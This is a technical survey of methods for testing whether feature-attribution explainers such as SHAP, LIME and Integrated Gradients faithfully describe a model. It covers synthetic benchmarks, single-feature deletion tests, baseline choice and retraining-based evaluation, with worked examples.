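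Every patch pixel matters, and adding or removing any one changes its colour's count by the same amount. Pixels of the colour being explained raise its probability, while pixels of the other patch colours lower it. Zhang and colleagues scored each explanation by F1, and an explainer needed at least 0.5 to pass. F1 combines precision (the share of assigned importance that falls on relevant pixels) with recall (the share of true importance that the explanation recovers).

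| Explainer | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | when the score ignored plus and minus signs | on positive or negative pixels separately |
| LIME | with segments from SAM | with segments from Felzenszwalb's algorithm |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | with the true background colour as baseline | with black as baseline |
| GradCAM | on positive pixels | not designed to find negative pixels |

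DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave pixels of the same colour opposite signs. LIME's result depended on the algorithm that first divides the image into segments, because LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same score. With a third algorithm, Quickshift, LIME passed at 0.5 but would have failed at 0.6. Integrated Gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline, a common default, although the true background was only slightly lighter. Most of these results apply to a particular setting rather than to the explainer as a whole.

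A failure is also more informative than a pass, which shows only that the explainer worked on this network. Zhang and colleagues treat one failure as proof that an explainer is not always faithful for models of the relevant type.

The hand-set network can also imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. Extra channels respond to any unplanned colour and disturb the pixel count through random connections. Zhang and colleagues used these channels to check a test that deletes pixels in order of importance. The test's ranking of explainers had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the ranking from the known answers when the channels were off, and 0.47 when they were on.

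### XAI-Units

Software engineers write unit tests to check one small piece of behaviour at a time, and Lee and colleagues apply the idea to explainers. Their library pairs small hand-built networks with matching datasets. These are five of the behaviours it tests:

- **Weighted sum.** The output is a linear formula.
- **Conflict.** One feature cancels another. A normal temperature is less reassuring, for example, if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.
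- **Interaction.** A category determines the weight of another feature, as when salary affects a credit score more for older clients.
- **Meaningful zero.** A value of zero changes the output, as a heart rate of zero should.
- **AND.** The output is true only if every input is true.

The scores below are mean squared errors between each explainer's scores and the library's reference scores, so lower is better.

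| Explainer | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | Meaningful zero | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

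Gradient-based explainers handle conflicts poorly. When one feature cancels another in the hand-built network, the gradient is zero, so both features get a score of zero even though removing the cancelling feature would change the output.

KernelSHAP's errors probably come from too few samples rather than a more fundamental flaw. With enough samples, its linear fit converges on the same Shapley values that Shapley sampling estimates, yet there was a large gap between the two methods. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the errors to the linear formula that KernelSHAP fits.

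Some of the other errors come from the reference scores. Suppose salary has a weight of 3 for older clients and 1 for younger ones, and an older client has a salary of 1, so the output is 3. The library first sets salary to zero, which lowers the output by 3, and then changes the age category, which has no further effect. It therefore gives salary a score of 3 and age a score of 0. Shapley values average over both orders and give salary 2 and age 1. These scores also describe the model reasonably, and arguably better, since age does affect the output, but the library counts them as an error.

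The meaningful-zero test has a similar flaw. Its reference score is the change in output when the feature is set to zero. If the feature is already zero, the output doesn't change and the reference score is zero, so an explainer gets no credit for marking the zero as important.

The library was more conclusive as a debugging tool. In one hand-built classifier, certain features add the same amount to every class's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. DeepLIFT, an explainer that passes differences from a baseline back through the layers, should give these features zero. The version in Captum, a popular software package, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and correcting it brought the error to zero.

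### What an untrained model leaves out

A hand-built network is known to follow the intended rule, so a wrong explanation can be blamed on the explainer, but the network is less realistic than a trained one. AttributionLab's colour detectors, for example, respond only to one exact shade, which is unusual for a trained network. Some explainers may fail on such a network for reasons that rarely matter on others.

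In XAI-Units, the error of Integrated Gradients on the conflict test fell from 0.175 on the hand-built network to 0.060 on a trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spread the cancellation over many neurons, leaving fewer gradients at exactly zero. In the other tests, most explainers did worse on trained networks, but those networks also departed from the intended formulas, so they may have caused part of the measured error.

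A compromise is to fix only part of a trained model's behaviour. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, 2022) does this with DiFull, a test in which some parts of the input cannot have influenced the output. Any importance assigned to those parts must be wrong, but the test doesn't determine how importance should be divided among the rest.

Lee and colleagues instead trained a small language model to reply with one fixed token whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They scored explanation methods based on how much importance each method gave that word. Deleting words one at a time scored a perfect 1.000, compared with 0.669 for Shapley sampling, 0.367 for LIME, 0.135 for KernelSHAP and 0.040 for Integrated Gradients. Deletion had an advantage because the planted behaviour depends on whether one word is present.

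### Removing parts from artificial birds

Another solution is to let the model learn any rule and then measure what it uses. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied viewpoints, lighting and background objects. Because the birds are computer-generated, the researchers can remove a wing and render the scene again to show the background it had hidden.

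A network trained only on complete birds might give odd outputs for one without a wing. To prevent this, Hesse and colleagues randomly removed between zero and five parts from the birds in half of the training images. The remaining parts can match several species, so the training target divides the probability equally among them.

They score an attribution by adding up the importance inside each part and applying Single Deletion to the parts, using rank correlation and the network's raw score for the correct species. The published scores run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no correlation. The results below, for three types of network, are converted back to ordinary rank correlations.

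| Explainer | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| GradCAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Input × gradient | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

RISE covers random areas of the image and averages the effects. It performed best of the four methods on the transformer but worse than Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, so a comparison on a single network could easily mislead.

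The explainers were much better at identifying useful parts than at ranking them. Hesse and colleagues listed every set of parts sufficient to identify each species and compared each explanation with the set it matched best. Integrated Gradients scored 0.92 out of 1 for ResNet-50. This comparison allows for networks that learn different rules, but it is lenient because an explanation can match one sufficient set while the network uses another.

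Hesse and colleagues suggest that the rankings may be weak because the explainers are poor at conveying relative importance, or because one score per part is too simple a description of the network.

### From birds to silhouettes, time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended the method to three other kinds of data. The reference score for a part is

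g = f(x) − f(x without the part)

For images, they turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes. Some species looked identical without colour, so 47 remained. To remove a part, they set its pixels to the background value.

Each time series was made by tracing a silhouette's outline and recording the distance from every outline point to a fixed centre, which gave sequences of up to 1,251 values. Parts were removed from the picture, and the outline was then traced again. The tables had three features and used a version of the ssin-2c rule. Each feature takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the intervention lowers a feature by one step.

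The models differed greatly in accuracy. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in predicting the class, were 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tables. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison, because the reference scores come from the model. They are right about the blame problem, since even a poor classifier gives a definite output when a part is removed.

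They compared the explanations with the reference scores by the overlap score, for which 1 is perfect.

| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |

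No explainer did well on the bird silhouettes, and their ranking depended on the measure. LIME ranked last on overlap but first, at 0.932, on a score for separating relevant pixels from irrelevant ones. The gradient scored 0.500 on that measure, no better than chance. LIME's segments followed the bird's outline, so it kept importance off the background but distributed it poorly among the bird's parts.

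KernelSHAP's result on time series may be near zero because the method treated every point in the sequence as a separate feature, although removing a part of the bird changes a whole stretch of points. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also mention KernelSHAP's small set of reference data as a possible factor.

### Why the gradient won on tables

The reference scores almost guarantee the gradient's high score of 0.980 on tables. Lowering a feature by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.01 times the slope. The overlap score uses only each feature's share of the total, so the factor of 0.01 cancels and what remains is very nearly the gradient.

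The other explainers measure something else. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP all used a baseline of zero, so their scores concern the effect of the feature's whole value. The rule behind the labels shows how far apart the two can be. Before the cut-off, it is

0.5 sin(πx1/2) + 0.25 sin(πx2/2) + 0.125 sin(πx3/2)

At the input (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), the importance divides up as follows.

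| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of lowering the feature by 0.01 | 23% | 51% | 26% |
| Effect of lowering the feature to zero | 65% | 23% | 12% |

The sine curve is almost flat at 0.9, so a small step in x1 changes the output least, although x1 contributes by far the most overall. An explanation that matched the second row exactly would have an overlap of only 0.58 with the first row. Scores of 0.56 to 0.64 are therefore poor evidence that the other explainers misdescribe the network.

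The small step needs no baseline and keeps every altered input within the range of the training data, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues present as advantages. But it also limits the test to small changes. For a loan applicant, such a test shows what a slightly higher income would do, but not how much their income contributed to the decision.

### Deletion as the answer key

The larger parts removed from the birds avoid this problem, but the difference between f(x) and f(x without the part) comes from a single deletion. An occlusion explainer that removed the same parts in the same way would get a perfect score by construction, whether or not deletion is a good definition of importance.

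With a baseline of zero, the reference scores for the worked model would be 4, 2, 0, 0 and 0. These are the scores of explanation B, which omits the redundant x3 and x4.

The birds probably contain similar redundancy. Hesse and colleagues chose 50 species from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, and two random combinations share only about one part in five on average. Two or three parts will often identify a species, so a network may lose little when one is deleted. Measuring the raw score helps because it can fall even when the predicted species stays the same. However, parts that substitute for one another can still look unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their deletion test assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real network may not do.

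The dataset could support a more thorough answer because its training images include birds with any number of parts missing, so a tester can remove several parts at once without producing unfamiliar images. Five parts have only 32 possible combinations, so a tester could render them all and calculate each part's exact Shapley value for the trained network.

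## The single-feature deletion test

Hesse and colleagues scored explanations of their bird networks by Single Deletion, the correlation between importance scores and the effects of deleting features one at a time. The test also works with ordinary data. For an input x with d features, the steps are:

1. Run the model on x and record the output f(x).
2. Replace feature i with its baseline value, leave the other features alone, and run the model again.
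3. Record the change, Δi = f(x) − f(x without i).
4. Restore the feature, then repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other feature.
5. Calculate the correlation between the changes Δ1 to Δd and the importance scores φ1 to φd.
6. Do the same for other inputs and average the correlations.

The test makes d + 1 model calls per input, one with each feature deleted and one with the original input. The worked model needs 6 calls, compared with 32 for exact Shapley values. An image 224 pixels square would need 50,177 calls if the tester deleted pixels one by one, so image tests usually delete patches. The changes in the model's output don't depend on the explanation, so the tester can use the same calls to score any number of explainers.

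### Scores for the four explanations

In the worked model, f(x) = 4x1 + 2x2 + 3 max(x3, x4), the output at (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) is 9. Deleting x1 lowers it to 5, and deleting x2 lowers it to 7. Deleting x3, x4 or x5 alone leaves it at 9, because x3 and x4 are redundant with each other and the model doesn't use x5. The changes are therefore Δ = (4, 2, 0, 0, 0).

| Explanation | Scores | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
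|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| B | 4, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 40, 20, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 0, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 4 | −0.66 | −0.46 |

To check A's figure, we start with the averages, which are 1.2 for the changes and 1.8 for A's scores. Multiplying each feature's two deviations from these averages and adding up the products gives 9.2. The squared deviations add up to 12.8 for the changes and 8.3 for the scores, so r = 9.2 / √(12.8 × 8.3), or about 0.89.

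The test detects the error in D, which gives the top score to a feature the model ignores. But it ranks B above A, reversing their order on synthetic data, because B's scores are exactly the changes that single deletions produce.

C gets a correlation of 1.00 although its scores are ten times too large, because the factor of ten cancels in the correlation formula. C's scores imply that deleting x1 would lower the output by 40, when the whole output is only 9. Scores of 104, 102, 100, 100 and 100 would also get a correlation of 1.00, despite giving 100 to the unused x5. The test measures only the pattern of the scores, so it can't show whether their sizes are right.

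*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that both the scores and the changes must vary for the correlation to be defined. If either list is constant, the formula becomes 0/0, even though the explanation may be right. For the model x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 at the same input, every deletion lowers the output by 1 and the correct scores are all 1, so the correlation is undefined. A tester should report how many inputs had an undefined correlation and not count them as zeros.

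With few features, a high correlation can also occur by chance. Shuffling B's scores at random would put the 4 on x1 one time in five, and the correlation would then be at least 0.69. This is a good reason to average over many inputs.

### Choices that change the result

The same model and explanation can get different results depending on how the test is run, so a reported result needs to include the procedure. For a classifier, one choice is whether to measure the change in a class's probability or in its logit, the raw score that the network converts into that probability. Suppose the worked model's output of 9 is a logit. Deleting x1 lowers the logit by 4 and deleting x2 lowers it by 2, a ratio of two to one. The probability starts at 0.9999 and falls by 0.0066 and 0.0008, a ratio of about eight to one. B's correlation is 1.00 when the test uses the logit and 0.93 when it uses the probability.

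Signs matter when some features push the output down. Deleting such a feature raises the output, so its Δ is negative, and a good signed explanation gives it a negative score. Some explainers report only magnitudes. If the changes are 4, 2 and −3 and the explainer gives 4, 2 and 3, the correlation is 0.28. Taking absolute values of the changes raises the correlation to 1.00, but then the test no longer checks whether the explainer gets the direction of each feature's effect right.

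Rank correlation is less sensitive than Pearson correlation to one very large change, but when thousands of scores are near zero, the ranking can be mostly noise.

Features that the model doesn't use and the explanation scores zero can raise a bad explanation's correlation. Suppose the worked model had 95 more unused inputs and D correctly scored them all zero. D's Pearson correlation would rise from −0.66 to 0.16, although it would still be wrong about x1 and x5. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) avoids this in a space of 32,768 features by correlating only the features with nonzero scores. However, the test can then miss important features that the explanation left out. For the original five-feature D, dropping the zero-scored x1 removes its worst mistake and raises its correlation to −0.14.

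Finally, the tester has to decide what counts as one feature. If x3 and x4 are grouped, deleting the group lowers the output by 3. A assigns the group a total of 3, and its score becomes 1.00, while B assigns it 0 and its score falls to 0.66. The baseline also matters, and the next section covers both it and redundancy.

### From occlusion maps to a correlation

Deleting part of an input to see how a model's output changes is older than the single-feature deletion test. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was recognising objects or just their surroundings. They moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In one photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and if the ball in the picture was still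 visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

A map of these drops is already an explanation, and it is the origin of the occlusion method. Zeiler and Fergus also used the grey square to check a different explanation, their pictures of the image patterns that activated particular groups of units inside the network. When the square covered the pattern shown in a picture, the activity of those units fell sharply, which was good evidence that the picture was accurate. Those units did not necessarily matter most for the final answer, though. In a photograph of a car, the most active group responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

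By 2018, researchers commonly removed the features that an explanation scored as important and measured the drop in the predicted class's probability. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) also correlated these drops with the importance scores. They tested LIME, SHAP and their own self-explaining neural network, SENN, on several small public datasets. LIME and SHAP each used 100 samples to estimate their scores.

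For tables of numbers, SENN calculates

f(x) = θ1(x)x1 + θ2(x)x2 + … + θd(x)xd

This looks like a linear formula, except that a neural network computes the coefficients separately for each input. A penalty during training keeps the coefficients from changing much between similar inputs, so that they can serve as the explanation.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola plotted the correlations by dataset and found that the test also worked on a version of SENN that learns its own features from images of handwritten digits. They argued that the test is more reliable for SENN than for other models because they could delete a feature from SENN by setting its coefficient to zero, whereas an ordinary image network needs black or average pixels in the feature's place.

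Setting a coefficient to zero avoids the need for a baseline, but it also makes the test easier to pass. SENN computes its coefficients from the full input, so x1 may still affect θ2 after θ1 is set to zero. The sum then falls by exactly θ1x1, whatever else x1 does inside the network. A high correlation for SENN is therefore partly a consequence of its formula, and is weaker evidence of fidelity than the same correlation for a model that had to process an altered input.

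### Deleting several features at once

Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) had already introduced a more general version of the test, called Sensitivity-n, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They deleted random sets of n features and correlated the drop in the class score with the total importance of each set. For every input, they drew 100 sets of each size they tested, from one feature to about 80% of all features.

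Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined essentially the same measure for any baseline, and it is now usually called faithfulness correlation:

faithfulness correlation = corr( Σ φi over i in S, f(x) − f(x without S) )

The correlation is calculated across sets S of one fixed size. When that size is one, the sum is a single feature's score, and the formula is the single-feature deletion test. Larger sizes usually require sampling because there are too many sets to test them all. For example, 20 features form 184,756 sets of ten.

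The worked model is small enough to try every set.

| Features deleted together | A | B and C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.00 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.79 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.73 | −0.90 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.52 | −0.98 |

A overtakes B once the sets contain two features, because some sets then include both x3 and x4. B's scores are what occlusion would produce, and Ancona and colleagues saw the same decline in real networks. Single-feature occlusion passed the size-one test by construction, but its correlation fell steadily in every experiment as the sets grew.

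Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley calculation restricted to one case. It measures what a feature adds when all the others are present, whereas the Shapley value of a feature in the worked model averages what it adds over all 16 sets of the other four. The two methods are certain to agree only if the model adds up the features' effects separately. Sarpong and Commey say that occlusion is unbiased if the deleted features are independent of the rest, but even if x3 and x4 were independent in the data, occlusion would give each a score of 0, while each would have a Shapley value of 1.5.

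On large images, the size of the deleted pieces can matter more than the choice of explainer. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) ran the test on two standard image networks. When individual pixels were deleted, every method scored in the bottom 10% of the scale, too close together to compare usefully. Deleting tiles of 8 × 8 pixels raised the scores to about 30%. Occlusion with tiles of the same size scored perfectly when few tiles were missing, because its scores were the same drops that the test measured.

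Bhatt and colleagues compared six explainers on census records (Adult), flower measurements (Iris) and hospital records (MIMIC). These results use a baseline of zero. The number after each dataset is how many features they deleted at once.

| Explainer | Adult, 2 | Iris, 2 | MIMIC, 10 | MIMIC, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
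| Gradient | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Input × gradient | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

They concluded that SHAP was the most faithful on the smaller datasets. They also observed that correlations rise with the size of the deleted set until it is large enough to contain all the informative features. The hospital results don't show a clear trend. Going from 10 deleted features to 20 raised three of the six correlations and lowered the other three, including DeepLIFT's, which fell by half.

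The table is probably noisy. SHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, yet on the flower data, which has only four features, one scored 0.67 and the other 0.32. Bhatt and colleagues also departed from the definition, which involves deleting many sets of features from one input. They deleted one random set from each of at least 50 inputs and correlated the logits after deletion with the importance of the deleted features. An input that starts with a high logit may still have a fairly high one after the deletion, so the correlation can reflect differences between inputs as well as the quality of the explanations.

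### A weather model with 166 input fields

Two studies from October 2026 apply the test to much larger models. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, present a tool for inspecting weather and ocean models. They used deletion to check the tool's explanations of a forecasting network that passes information between points on a graph of the globe. The network takes in the state of the atmosphere 12 hours and 6 hours before the forecast time, as 166 input fields. Each field is one variable, such as temperature at a certain height, at one of the two times.

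They replaced one whole field at a time with its average in the training data and recorded the absolute change in a single forecast value. This took 167 model runs, whereas deleting each of the roughly 4.8 million input values separately would have taken millions. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the change for each field and that field's share of the total importance according to Integrated Gradients.

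They never deleted the latest local value of the forecast variable, because the network has a direct connection that carries this value to the output, so any explainer that ranked it first would look good. They also correlated the changes with the size of each field's input values, to check whether larger inputs simply had larger effects.

The tests covered two forecasts for Hurricane Laura in 2020, 50 forecast values chosen at random, and 50 where the model made its largest errors. Integrated Gradients tracked the changes better than input size did, and input × gradient, which is faster, also did well. Including the large errors is useful because developers are most likely to want an explanation when a forecast has gone wrong.

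A field's importance is the sum of its absolute scores over the whole map, which probably lowers the correlations. If a field pushes the forecast up by 3 in one region and down by 3 in another, it gets an importance of 6, but deleting the whole field may change almost nothing. The explanation could be correct in both regions and still do badly on the test.

### Deleting words, layout and image patches

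*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explainers on models that process documents such as forms, receipts and scanned letters. The benchmark has 17 metrics, eight datasets, four models and three tasks: classifying documents, answering questions about them and labelling their words. Depending on the model, up to three parts of a word can be deleted: its text, its place in the word order and its position on the page. One of the models also takes the page as an image, which the benchmark divides into patches.

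One version of the test, Faithfulness Estimation, replaces groups of features with a baseline and calculates the Pearson correlation between the signed changes in probability and the importance scores. Occlusion and feature ablation, a closely related method, scored much higher than the other explainers.

That result is largely circular because feature ablation's scores are the same drops in output that the test measures, with the same groups and baselines. Occlusion differs slightly because it slides a window of eight text tokens (words or pieces of words) along the document, four tokens at a time.

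Saifullah and colleagues name occlusion the most faithful method overall. They have other evidence for this, but many of their other fidelity metrics also delete features. Raw attention's good result is harder to attribute to circularity, because the method uses a network's internal attention weights and deletes nothing. It was among the top four methods for overall fidelity, along with occlusion, feature ablation and Integrated Gradients.

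The benchmark also includes a variant of the test that ignores signs and uses rank correlation. Its rankings of the explainers agreed only weakly with those of Faithfulness Estimation, so such small choices can change which explainer ranks first. The number of features deleted together mattered much less, as Faithfulness correlation produced very similar rankings whether the sets contained 20%, 40% or 60% of the groups.

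A model that labels every word in a document makes many predictions to explain, but running it once on an altered document gives a new output for all of them. Sharing deletions across predictions made occlusion about 25 times faster on receipts with 26 predictions each, and up to 189 times faster on forms with 179. The single-feature test could save as much time, because the order of deletion doesn't matter if the tester restores each feature before deleting the next. Saifullah and colleagues delete groups in order of importance, which differs between predictions, so they have to run the test separately for each one.

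## Baselines, unrealistic inputs and redundant features

Single-feature deletion replaces a feature's value with a baseline because the model needs a value for every input. The choice of baseline can change which explainer scores best.

### How the baseline can change the winner

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, f(x) = w1x1 + … + wdxd. If bi is the baseline for feature i, deleting that feature changes the output by

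Δi = wi(xi − bi)

With a baseline of zero, deleting a feature from a linear model changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, the feature's whole contribution. With the dataset average as the baseline, the change is only the weight times the feature's distance from the average. Deleting income would then change nothing for a loan applicant with an average income, however much weight the model gave it.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best explainer for a linear model depends on the choice of baseline. Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by wixi, which favours explainers that rank features by wixi, including input × gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the feature changes the output by wi times the noise, regardless of the feature's value xi. This favours explainers that report the slope wi, namely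 the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

For f(x) = 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 at the input (1, 2, 6), the gradient gives scores of 3, 2 and 1, and input × gradient gives 3, 4 and 6. Zeroing the features one at a time lowers the output by 3, 4 and 6, so the correlation between scores and output changes is 1.00 for input × gradient and −0.98 for the gradient. Adding noise to each feature instead changes the output by 1.5, 1 and 0.5 on average, so the correlation becomes −0.98 for input × gradient and 1.00 for the gradient.

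The swap depends on ignoring the direction of the changes. The noise is never negative, so it raises the output wherever a weight is positive. Picard and colleagues miss this in their proof, where they treat the output as falling fastest when the features with the largest weights are deleted first.

Their proofs and experiments all concern sequential deletion, in which the tester removes features in order of importance, without restoring any, and adds up the model's outputs along the way. A low total counts as good. The linear argument also applies to single deletion because each feature in a linear model has the same effect regardless of which others are present.

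The experiments apply less directly. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 explainers on ResNet-50, a standard image network, using 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations. The baselines included black, average colours, two kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The explainers' ranking varied greatly between baselines, and the results were similarly unstable with a vision transformer.

Insertion, the reverse procedure, starts with an image made entirely of baseline and restores the most important pixels first. It ranked the explainers much more consistently on ResNet-50, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. The consistency may therefore reflect how the network handles such images more than it reflects the explainers. Most of the deletion score came from early steps, when the images were still fairly normal. Single deletion takes only the first of those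 steps, which is somewhat reassuring.

A medical example shows how much an extreme baseline can hide. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) ran sequential deletion on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The numbers below are areas under the model's confidence curve, so lower is better.

| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
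|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| GradCAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches were replaced with black, a value far below anything in the test scans, every explainer scored about the same as a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of GradCAM, scored slightly worse. Using the darkest value in each scan instead separated the explainers from chance much better, although that is also a fixed dark patch. GradCAM and Gradient Attention Rollout each rank first in some columns, but their confidence intervals overlap, so their order is little evidence that either is better.

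Attention masking removes a patch from the transformer's calculations, so it needs no replacement value. Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled of the four options. But it works only for transformers, and only for whole patches.

### Choosing a baseline

One remedy is to test each explanation with the baseline that produced it. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) argues that using a different baseline can bias the evaluation, since most attributions make sense only relative to their own baseline. For example, if Integrated Gradients starts from a black image, the deletion test should replace pixels with black. However, scores from explainers with different baselines are then no longer comparable, because they come from different tests.

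*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the standard practice of using two baselines, replacing pixels with zero for deletion and with a blurred copy of the image for insertion. If an explainer does well on one curve and badly on the other, the reason may be that it suits one baseline better.

Picard and colleagues propose a baseline tailored to each model. When they gave ResNet-50 images consisting entirely of an ordinary baseline, it confidently assigned most of them to a class, so a grey square that looks empty to a person evidently still carries information for the network. Their baseline is an image optimised to bring the signals entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. It removed more information than ordinary baselines while staying closer to the training data.

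Computing this baseline requires access to the network's internals and a separate optimisation for each model, and the optimisation may not find the best image. Comparisons between models would also use a different baseline for each model.

### When the altered input is the problem

Blanking a feature can change the model's output because the model relied on that feature or because the altered input is unrealistic. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls the systematic distortion caused by such inputs "missingness bias".

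Suppose a network follows the worked model's formula on realistic inputs, but its output falls by 5 whenever x5 is zero, a value that never occurs in the training data. The single-deletion changes become 4, 2, 0, 0 and 5. Explanation B's correlation falls from 1.00 to 0.42 and A's from 0.89 to 0.02, while D's rises from −0.66 to 0.32. D now scores higher than A, even though it wrongly gives its top score to x5. The network's output really does drop by 5 when x5 is deleted, but this drop doesn't affect any prediction it makes in normal use.

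The distortion does harm only if it varies between features. If every deletion lowered the output by an extra 5, the Pearson correlations wouldn't change. The distortion is unlikely to be this uniform for image patches, because a black patch barely alters a dark corner but puts a conspicuous square in a bright sky.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* reports that a simple correction to the model's outputs can greatly reduce the bias without retraining. This would be by far the easiest remedy, but the test would then score the corrected outputs instead of the model's original ones.

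The tester can also fill the gap with something realistic, such as pixels from a generative image model, but a good guess can restore the information that the tester meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Whether the tester deletes the snow or the dog, the generative model fills the gap with snow, so deleting the dog adds to the evidence the classifier uses. They also show two quite different deletions that led to almost the same reconstructed picture, and so to the same score.

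The same thing happens in tabular data with correlated features. In the earlier example of f(x) = x1 at the input (1, 1), if x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.99, the best guess for a missing x1 is 0.99. Deleting x1 then lowers the output by only 0.01, even though x1 is the only feature the model uses.

Picard and colleagues found the same conflict among ordinary baselines. Those that removed more information also produced stranger images, as measured by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation.

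### Retraining after removal

The other approach is to retrain the model on altered inputs, so that the altered inputs used in testing resemble its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a four-step method for doing this, called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR).

1. Run the explainer on every image in the training and test sets.
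2. Replace the most important 10% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A good explainer should make accuracy fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 explainers on three large image datasets and trained five networks for each setting, a total of 1,350 training runs. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine explanations of many noisy copies of an image, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, did much better.

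The strongest evidence for retraining comes from random deletion. The original network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, which the original network couldn't use in that form.

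Their test on artificial data is less convincing. The data had 16 features that shared a source of noise, and only four of them carried information about the label. They deleted the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until they began deleting the four informative features. Hooker and colleagues take this as proof that the test without retraining is misleading. However, a least-squares model fitted to such data will generally use the other 12 features to cancel the shared noise, so at least part of the drop without retraining correctly showed that the model depended on them.

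ROAR evaluates a different model from the one under study, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose x1 and x5 are identical in every row and the original model uses only x1. A correct explanation identifies x1 as the feature used. When the tester deletes x1 and retrains, the new model uses x5 instead and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation looks worthless. ROAR therefore comes closer to testing which features hold information about the label than which ones the original model used.

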